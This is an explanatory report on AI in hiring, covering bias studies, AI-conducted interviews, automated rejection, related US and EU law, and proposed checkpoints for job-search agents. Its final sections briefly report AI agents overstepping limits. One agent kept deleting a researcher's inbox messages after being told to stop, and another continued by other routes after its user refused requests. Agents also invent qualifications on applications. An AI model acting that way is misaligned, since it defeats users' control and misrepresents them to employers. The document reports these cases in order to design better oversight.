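Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did correct their software. They search a database of more than 180,000 resumes for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they may use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analyzed 58,765 jobs that the recruiters handled over 27 months. For each method, they divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected, so a ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of being selected.

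| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI system alone, using its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list improved on it. The people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79, and those they later found through their own searches had a ratio of 0.88.

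The comparison between the last two rows of the table is weaker than it looks because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed, so the two groups of jobs differed. The ratio also covers all available resumes, whether or not the person suited the job. If Jobindex had more jobs for electricians than for nurses, the ratio would fall below 1 even if nobody treated women unfairly. The evidence that recruiters improved on the list is stronger because it compares their choices with the AI's for the same jobs. Kaya works for Jobindex, which built the system.

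The two studies differ in ways that could explain why one group of reviewers adopted the bias and the other reduced it. Wilson's participants had four minutes and had to choose from the five people they were shown. Jobindex's recruiters looked at about 106 resumes per job, contacted about 23 people and could search far beyond the AI's list. They also didn't see names, photos or gender. The gender balance improved as recruiters moved from search results to opening resumes to contacting people, which suggests that time and attention helped. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is tentative.

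It does suggest looking at how much time and information an employer's review process gives recruiters. Recruiters with five minutes to approve a ranked list of ten similar people will probably adopt whatever bias the list has. They have a real chance of correcting it if they can open the rejected applications, search for other candidates and see the totals for the past month.

Recruiters' experience alone is a poor safeguard against AI errors. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who doubted AI still tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good. Dell'Acqua compared this to falling asleep at the wheel. Buying better software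 may therefore make an employer's reviewers less careful.

Reviewers can also make biased choices from a balanced list. In another experiment that Kaya and Bogers cite, people chose from lists with equal numbers of women and men. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias for some professions, but for others the reviewers' own preferences reintroduced it.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. Most said that they alone made the hiring decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. But they also described AI writing the job description, the interview questions and the guide for scoring answers, then filtering the applicants and summarizing their responses.

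One recruiter saw no need to double-check whom the filter removed. Another would "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because the agent did only what it was told and the recruiter remained responsible. Those are good reasons to hold the recruiter responsible, but they don't mean that the recruiter made the decision. Interviews should reveal the agent's mistakes among the 15%, but nobody will find its mistakes among the other 85% without opening those applications.

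Summaries can influence a decision less visibly than rankings. Suppose the payroll clerk tells an interviewer about spotting that a company had deducted the wrong pension contributions for a year. If the AI's summary leaves this out, the hiring manager will compare the clerk with other candidates without knowing about it. The manager could read the transcript, but one recruiter told Surati and colleagues that people very rarely do.

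These interviews can't show how often AI changed a hiring decision, or whether the decisions got worse. The researchers approached 560 people to find most of their participants, and those who agreed may not be typical. But the interviews show why an applicant learns very little from the statement "a human makes every decision." What that person read and whether they could easily have decided otherwise matter more.

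AI may also make the human part of hiring less fair. Several recruiters had grown suspicious of resumes that matched the advertisement too well, and relied more on instinct and cultural fit. One admitted that this left "so much room for bias". Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were getting worse at evaluating applicants. If that continues, employers will increasingly rely on human review that is becoming less useful.

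### Letting AI conduct the interview

Of the employer's steps, interviewing has the strongest evidence for automation. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer.

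Jabarian and Henkel (2025) reported in an earlier version of their paper that the jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines and that the AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI. They also reported that 9.73% of applicants in the AI group received offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group, or about one extra offer for every 97 applicants.

The additional offers did not lead to more bad hires, as would be expected if recruiters had simply become too generous. Applicants in the AI group were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Among applicants who had accepted an offer, those in the AI group were still 6% more likely to be there. In the 2026 version, the people hired after AI interviews were also no less productive. About 60% of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed had expected AI interviews to be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does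 AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI's main advantage was consistency. When many recruiters conduct interviews, one may forget to ask about shift work and another may talk too much, so a weak interview could reflect the applicant or the interviewer. The AI followed the same guide each time and still asked follow-up questions. Even so, only 42% of its interviews met the researchers' standard for covering the required topics, compared with 39% of the human ones.

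Another difference between the groups may have contributed. Recruiters scored the interviews they conducted, but they also scored the AI's interviews, in which they took no part. A recruiter who isn't thinking of the next question can pay more attention to the answers. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews. An employer might get some of the same benefit by having one person interview and another decide, but the experiment didn't test this.

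Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI interviewer, and people with lower test scores were more likely to do so. Applicants reported gender discrimination less often after AI interviews (3.3%) than after human ones (6.0%). However, 5% of applicants in the AI group ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems. These are good reasons to let applicants ask for a person.

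The results may not apply to every job. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI currently seems best suited to jobs with many applicants and structured interviews. A small firm that interviews four people for one payroll job gains less from consistency, because one manager can interview all four. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory role at the recruitment firm after the study, though the firm had no part in the analysis.

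### Interviews with nobody on the other side

One-way interviews, another kind of automated interview, put many people off. The applicant records answers to written questions, and neither a person nor an AI responds. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live video interview with a person, 68% took part, and of those invited to a one-way interview, 40% completed it.

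The live interview is a fairer comparison than clicking a link, because clicking is so easy, although only 94 people were in the live interview group. Compared with live interviews, the one-way format made the employer lose about four in ten of the applicants it would otherwise have interviewed. Strong candidates dropped out too, including those with the most experience. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview.

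Whether a machine would judge them seems to have mattered much less to applicants. Avery and colleagues told some that AI would evaluate their recordings and others that people would. Completion was 3 points lower in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate survey experiment, 606 people with suitable skills considered the one-way format less fair than a live interview and expected the employer to have invited more competitors to it. Applicants may reasonably hesitate to spend half an hour talking to a camera when the employer hasn't committed any staff time in return.

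### Who scores interviews better

Avery and colleagues also used the recordings to compare human and machine judgment. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews. The recruiters watched or listened to the answers, while the AI had only the transcripts. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn to see who had found a new job or role.

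The AI's scores predicted who had a new job or role better than the recruiters' scores did. About 44% of the applicants had one. The chance was about 51% for applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation above average and about 37% for those one standard deviation below. For the recruiters' scores, the figures were about 48% and 40%.

The AI's shortlists were also more diverse. Men made up 59% of the people who completed interviews, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. These figures don't show which shortlist was fairer, because nobody knows how many of the best candidates were men.

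The recruiters' scores had several weaknesses that supporters of automation point to. Recruiters tended to give later answers scores similar to the first. Some similarity is natural, since a good candidate may answer every question well. But the recruiters' later scores hardly improved predictions based on their first, while each additional AI score helped. Their scores also varied by time of day, although they saw applicants in random order, and scores from late in the day predicted less. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, which made it hard to tell candidates apart.

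The study didn't measure how anyone performed at work. Finding a new job is an imperfect measure of ability, and it may favor the AI. More than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the same interview platform. If some applicants were later scored by the same tool at another employer, its scores would help predict who got a job even if they were poor predictors of who would do it well.

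### Collecting information and rejecting people

Neither experiment shows what happens when software rejects people on its own. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, a person made every hiring decision. Avery and colleagues compared scores, but did not compare employees hired by AI with those hired by recruiters. An employer can cite the first as evidence that AI can conduct an interview and the second as evidence that AI can help judge one, but together they do not show that AI can safely do the whole job.

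An interview produces a record that a person can still judge. If the AI doesn't ask the clerk about payroll software, a recruiter who reads the transcript can notice and call the clerk. But a rejection ends the process, so nobody at the employer has a reason to look again. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that wrongly passing a candidate at screening wastes interview time, while wrongly rejecting one usually means losing that candidate for good.

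There is still a serious case for letting software reject people. Many applicants don't get a careful human reading now, and without an automatic rejection they may get no reply at all. Software can apply the same standard to all 400 applications, whatever the time of day.

People also make clear mistakes. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants chose the obviously unqualified candidate in 15% of the rounds, and the researchers had to exclude those rounds from their analysis.

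Employers can also test software in ways they can't test a recruiter. They can run a thousand applications through it, change only the names and run them again. A recruiter would remember the first round, or guess the purpose of the second. If recruiters mostly adopt the software's ranking, their approval adds delay and makes the decision look more carefully considered than it was. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on the same experiment, argues that rules requiring human involvement don't solve this problem.

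Some research supports going further. Jabarian and Henkel cite a study by Cowgill in which letting AI override human hiring decisions affected how often candidates accepted offers and how productive they were. Avery and colleagues list the same study among the evidence that algorithms may improve the quality and diversity of hiring. They also describe a simulation by Li and colleagues, based on past applications, in which resume-screening algorithms chose candidates with more potential than those recruiters had picked.

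But being better than recruiters on average is not enough to justify rejecting someone without further review. In the data from Avery and colleagues, the AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores explained less than 1%. More than a third of the people whose AI scores were well below average still found a new job or role. Scores this weak can help a recruiter decide whose application to read first, but they give little reason to be confident that any particular person should be rejected.

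The inconsistency of human recruiters also helps applicants, because one recruiter may see what another missed. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of the suitable people who apply. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable clerk is about six in a million. If all ten use the same software and it makes the same mistakes each time, the chance is 30%. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second they all fall on the same people, who could be out of work for a long time. Real employers are somewhere between the two cases, since recruiters share prejudices and companies set up the same software differently.

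Applicants' idea of a fair selection process includes questions relevant to the job, a chance to show what they can do, consistent and respectful treatment, and an explanation, according to research cited by Zhao and Wei. Software may treat applicants more consistently than people do. But an applicant who believes a rejection was a mistake needs someone who can look at the application and change the decision. Employers may also have legal duties here, and a lawsuit against Workday concerns who is responsible for biased screening.

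For now, the evidence supports letting software conduct structured interviews, pull facts from resumes and suggest whose application to read first. It doesn't support rejecting people based on a predicted fit score when nobody has read their applications. Using the score to set the reading order has the same effect if the recruiter stops partway. If a recruiter reads only the first 50 of 400 applications, the employer has rejected the other 350 applicants based on their scores. Reading some applications from further down the list would at least show the employer what kind of people it is missing.

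A recruiter's judgment adds little when a rule depends on a fact, such as whether the applicant has a license the job requires. A prompt automatic rejection may also be kinder than a month of silence. But the requirement may be unnecessary, or the answer on the form may be wrong, perhaps because the applicant's agent guessed it. The employer can catch wrong answers by having the software quote the disqualifying answer to the applicant and allow a few days for a correction before the rejection takes effect. A clerk whose agent ticked the wrong box about a work permit could then correct it with one reply.

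## What the law and the job sites require

If a clerk's AI agent ticks the box stating that an application is true, American law will usually treat the clerk as having ticked it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody on either side has looked at its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts contracts made through electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A clerk who set up an agent and told it to apply for jobs would therefore have trouble arguing that the applications were not their own.

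An application is not usually an employment contract, but the form may contain smaller agreements, such as to settle disputes by arbitration or allow a background check, and an agent can accept these on the clerk's behalf. The uniform act lets people undo some mistakes they make while dealing with another party's program, if they get no chance to correct them. It does little for a clerk whose own agent made the error, especially if the form had a review page.

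### A false statement the applicant never read

Courts generally hold people to what they sign, whether or not they read it. The practical consequences of a false statement of fact depend on what the employer can do about it.

The most likely consequence of a false answer is losing the job. Many application forms include a warning that the employer may dismiss someone whenever it discovers a false answer. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss people without giving a reason, so it doesn't have to prove that the applicant knew about the invented qualification.

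The false claim can also weaken the clerk's position in a later dispute. Suppose the employer illegally dismisses the clerk because of age, then discovers the invented qualification while preparing its defense. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), if the employer would have dismissed the clerk for the false claim alone, back pay generally stops on the day the employer discovered it.

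Criminal liability usually requires more than carelessness. In *R v Andrewes* (2022), the UK Supreme Court upheld an order for a man to hand over about £97,000 after he lied about his degrees and experience to become chief executive of a hospice. He had also received a two-year prison sentence. He knew he was lying, unlike a clerk who never saw a false line. But American courts can treat people as knowing something if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. A clerk who has watched an agent invent certificates and then turns off the review screen to avoid seeing more is in a much weaker position than one who was merely careless.

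The rules for federal jobs are stricter. Knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison. The government can also bar people from federal jobs for up to three years for an intentional false statement in an application. OPM's May 2025 hiring plan added short essay questions for many federal jobs and asked applicants to certify that they had used their own words and no AI. An agent that writes such an essay and makes that certification has made a false statement, even if every fact in the essay is correct.

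### When the user agrees and the site doesn't

LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members to use "bots or other unauthorized automated methods" on its services, and LinkedIn can restrict or close the accounts of members who break its rules. LinkedIn's own application assistant is allowed because LinkedIn runs it. The job site Indeed also restricts automated use, and it blocked the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Employers whose careers pages run on Greenhouse or Workday may add their own instructions, so an agent can't assume that one employer permits what another does.

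A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was about whether an agent also breaks the law by ignoring such rules. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent, called the Assistant, that users can tell to shop for them in their own Amazon accounts. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out, but Comet didn't identify it as an AI agent. That identification would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court issued an injunction against Perplexity, but the appeals court put it on hold.

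On August 4, 2026, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Circuit Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. The Assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The panel concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

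Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling helps a clerk who lets a browser agent use their LinkedIn account, because it makes a hacking claim against the agent's maker less likely to succeed. It helps less with services that run everything on their own machines. If a company's server logs in to LinkedIn as the clerk, the company is contacting LinkedIn directly, whereas Perplexity did not contact Amazon directly. Smith left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be considered the one gaining access. The ruling also decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify an injunction, and the case went back to the district court.

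The ruling doesn't protect users from the sites' own terms, either. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks how this affects Perplexity's users, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead.

An earlier LinkedIn case shows how much a site's terms can matter. In 2022, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't hacking. Later that year, a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. LinkedIn would gain little by suing a payroll clerk, but it could easily close the clerk's account, and the clerk would lose years of professional contacts in the middle of a job search.

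### Automated rejection under European data law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The software doesn't have to use AI, so a simple rule that rejects everyone who ticks "no" on an application question can count as automated processing.

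Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. European data regulators say in guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a shortlist. Mass applications could therefore make automatic rejection easier to justify. Even then, an employer relying on contractual necessity or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

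An employer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the software's decisions without reviewing them. According to the same guidance, the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The recruiter who told Surati and colleagues about moving candidates forward "almost blindly" would probably fail this test.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it when deciding whom to refuse. A fit score that determines which 50 of 400 applications a recruiter reads may well count as one too, though the case was not about hiring.

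### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it is intended for recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Act allows such software but prohibits most systems that infer emotions in the workplace. The European Commission's guidance extends that ban to job interviews.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

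These duties don't require a person to read every application. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for some biometric identification systems. An employer could meet the oversight duty by having a trained recruiter monitor the results, check a sample and correct the system when needed. This might catch bias better than hurriedly approving every case.

The AI Act's duties for recruitment software were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include recruitment, will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Until then, European applicants must rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

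A job-search agent probably isn't high-risk under these rules, because it selects jobs rather than people. But AKOS notes that the EU did not postpone the duties for AI systems that interact directly with people. Their makers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement seems to cover an agent that answers a recruiter's emails in the clerk's name.

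Since December 2, 2026, makers of existing AI systems have also had to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, except in tools that only help with ordinary editing. The mark could let an employer recognize an AI-written cover letter, but it may not survive being pasted into a form or lightly rewritten.

### State and city rules in the United States

No federal law requires a human to review a rejection, but several states and New York City have their own rules about hiring software. In the table, a bias audit is an independent test of whether a tool selects people of different sexes and races at different rates.

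| Place | What the employer has to do | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Get a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California, civil rights rules | Avoid discriminating through automated systems, and keep records for four years | October 2025 |
| Illinois | Tell applicants about AI in hiring, and avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect | January 2026 |
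| California, privacy rules | Give notice, and in some cases offer an opt-out or a human appeal | January 2027 |

New York City's law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool isn't covered. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. But a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement weak, so an employer that ignores the law may not expect to be fined.

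California's privacy rules come closest to the European approach. They apply to larger businesses whose software replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A decision counts as human only if the person making it knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Employers don't have to offer an opt-out if they let applicants appeal to a qualified person. They also don't have to offer one if the software only assesses ability to do the job, works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, so many rejected applicants may never get a right to have a person read their application.

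Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use their reliance on AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

Colorado's rules are less settled. HR Dive (2026) reported in March that a state law due to take effect at the end of June would require employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. Colorado had already postponed the law once, so employers there should check its current text and effective date.

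### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. The case has moved slowly, and nearly every ruling so far concerns which claims can go ahead.

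Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of Mobley's complaint in January 2024 because it didn't explain why a software company should be liable for employers' decisions, but she let him amend it. The new version added details, such as a rejection he received less than an hour after submitting an application at 12:55 a.m.

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed much of the new version to proceed. Lin rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he hadn't shown that it found workers for employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. That left claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it.

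Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She saw no difference between delegating that job to software and delegating it to a person. She gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, no one would be.

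Her reasoning depended on Mobley's allegation that Workday's software took part in decisions and didn't just apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way". A vendor whose software only enforces an employer's own rule about work permits might have a better defense. The midnight rejection doesn't show which kind of software rejected Mobley, because a simple rule can also reject someone at that hour, but at that stage he only had to make his claim plausible.

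In May 2025, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other people aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Lin relied mostly on the allegations, as courts usually do at this stage, and noted that Workday could later ask her to break up the group. In July 2025, she added to the group applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

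Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin disagreed in March 2026, although HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have read the law Workday's way. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a commentary by employment lawyer Bussing, plays down the ruling because courts had allowed such claims for years. Still, the disagreement between courts makes the question a likely point for appeal. Lin refused to let Workday appeal it immediately, in a ruling reported on July 6, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

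On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, including those of applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday could be liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are.

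She also allowed a claim that the software can screen out ill or disabled people by detecting signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add it, without deciding whether it was true. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday told Reuters the allegations are false and its tools look only at qualifications.

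An earlier ruling may make the facts harder to establish. In May 2026, a magistrate judge allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The public may therefore never see the tests that Workday cites when it calls its tools fair.

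More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that each employer chose whether to switch the features on. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that didn't.

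That last point is weaker than it sounds, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A tool could make older applicants' chances much worse without changing the kind of answer they get. Checking for this would require comparing rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages.

Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. She has decided that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent and that applicants can bring this kind of age claim in her court. No court has yet found that Workday acted as an agent, that its software disadvantaged anyone or that it broke the law.

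### Whether a person has to take part

European law comes closest to requiring human involvement when an employer rejects an applicant. In practice, the exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR often reduce this to a right to human review afterwards, which helps only applicants who know that software rejected them and ask for the review. American law mostly lets employers automate the decision but holds them responsible if the result is discriminatory.

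None of these laws has a general rule that applicants must read an application or submit it themselves. The uniform act on electronic transactions was even written for programs that act without review. But a particular form may require the applicant to take part, for example by asking them to declare that they have read the application or, for a federal job, that they wrote the essay themselves. A site can also ban outside agents.

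There is a reasonable case for treating employers' software and applicants' agents differently. An employer's software makes decisions about other people, who usually can't inspect it, while an applicant's agent acts for the person who chose to use it and can check its work. The law gives much less protection to others affected by an application sent without review, such as an applicant who loses an interview to someone with an invented qualification. That applicant is unlikely to find out, and even then probably couldn't successfully sue the person who sent the application.

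## How to set checkpoints and limits

The law mostly leaves applicants to decide how closely to supervise an agent, so the payroll clerk has to choose where it should stop. A job seeker could follow these six steps, and a company that builds agents could make them the default:

1. Check once the facts that every application will reuse.
2. Let the agent search and score freely, and look at a sample of what it rejected.
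3. Read each document as a set of changes to the checked facts.
4. Make the agent stop at any screening question that has no stored answer.
5. Approve each application before it goes out.
6. Keep a log, a daily cap, a list of excluded employers and a way to stop everything at once.

Nobody has tested the six steps together. Much of the evidence for them comes from people supervising coding agents and office assistants, so it applies to job applications only by analogy.

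### Facts, searches and changes

The clerk starts by writing a record of perhaps fifty facts, such as employers, dates, duties, qualifications and notice period. Each entry should be specific enough to be plainly true or false, such as "Prepared the monthly payroll for one department" rather than "extensive payroll experience". *JobOS*, an early-stage open-source job-search tool, builds a similar record during setup by extracting experience highlights from a resume, which the user confirms, edits or rejects one by one. Abhinav suggests that the record could also draw on performance reviews and self-appraisals. The clerk might find forgotten work in these, but a self-appraisal written to win a raise needs checking too.

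Facts that change should have an expiry date, after which the agent has to ask again. The agent should never automatically reuse answers about disability or criminal convictions. JobOS has a similar rule against silently reusing restricted answers.

The agent can then search all night. Once a week, it should show the clerk about twenty rejected listings, mostly ones that fell just below the fit cut-off or belonged to a large group rejected by a single rule, because a random sample would contain very few suitable jobs.

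When the agent drafts a resume, the clerk should see every added, changed or deleted line next to the matching entry in the record. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) supports showing the source itself. In its experiment, 162 people judged AI-generated answers about science articles. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

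People who saw the paragraphs accepted 65% of the answers and spent about 33 seconds on each one they judged correctly, compared with 46 seconds for people who had the whole article. People who saw explanations spent only 25 seconds but accepted 86.5% of the answers, so they let many more errors through. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, and asking it to argue against the answer might have helped more. For now, a resume tool should show the clerk's own record beside a new line and not argue that the line is fair. To check the summary at the top of the resume, which combines many facts, the clerk should reread the whole record.

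Checking in a fixed order also helps with long documents. Takano checked numbers first, then credentials, qualifiers such as "basic", tools and skills, boundaries between fields of work, gaps, and finally the requirements in the job advertisement.

### Where the agent stops

If a form asks whether the clerk has ever worked for a competitor and the record has no answer, the agent should save the form and move on to another application. The clerk can answer several such questions together in the evening. The agent should store each answer with the exact question.

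This applies even when several answers would be acceptable. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people supervising agents were frustrated when the agent chose among valid options without asking them. For example, a clerk who could start on either the 1st or the 15th may have a reason to prefer one.

When the clerk refuses a request, the agent should stop work on that application until the clerk returns to it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee described refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. For example, if the clerk declines to give a salary figure, the agent shouldn't look for a recruitment agency that doesn't ask for one.

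The agent should also stop for a check after it drafts the resume and before it writes anything else. Otherwise, an invented duty in the resume can spread to the letter and the form, and the clerk has to find it in three places. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checkpoints during the task cut the total time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

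The final approval should cover one exact version of the application. If the agent changes a word afterwards, or the employer's site adds a question, the approval should lapse. JobOS ties approval to a particular revision and accepts it only from the person's own input, so an agent connected to the tool can't approve its own draft.

Software outside the model has to enforce these stops. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop button for a job-search agent should therefore cut its access to the browser and mailbox and cancel everything in the queue, not just send the model a message asking it to stop.

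The same software should count submissions and check each employer against the excluded list. At four minutes per application, a cap of ten a day means 40 minutes of reading, about as much as someone with a job can manage in an evening. The log should keep the exact resume and answers, the time of approval and the employer's confirmation. The clerk will need the log when a recruiter calls, or when a fact in the record turns out to be wrong and several employers need a correction.

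### Why people approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of requests to take a single action, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the requests are probably safe.

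In a more worrying experiment from the same announcement, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly misleading, because the people who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, a clerk shouldn't expect to read the fiftieth request as carefully as the first.

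Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes. One reason may be that plans are wrong more often than single commands, but people may also pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A job-search agent should therefore ask for approval of a whole application, with the risky parts at the top, instead of asking about each of its thirty fields.

Many people grant permanent permissions to stop an agent's requests for approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three said they read requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust. Aplyr suggests that users review applications for a few days and then switch to automatic submission, but if a user approved the last twenty applications in ten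 seconds each, those approvals are no evidence that the agent is ready to submit applications unreviewed.

Well-written text makes careful reading harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden fault. The code passed the checks provided, and participants fixed only 28 of 71 faults. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

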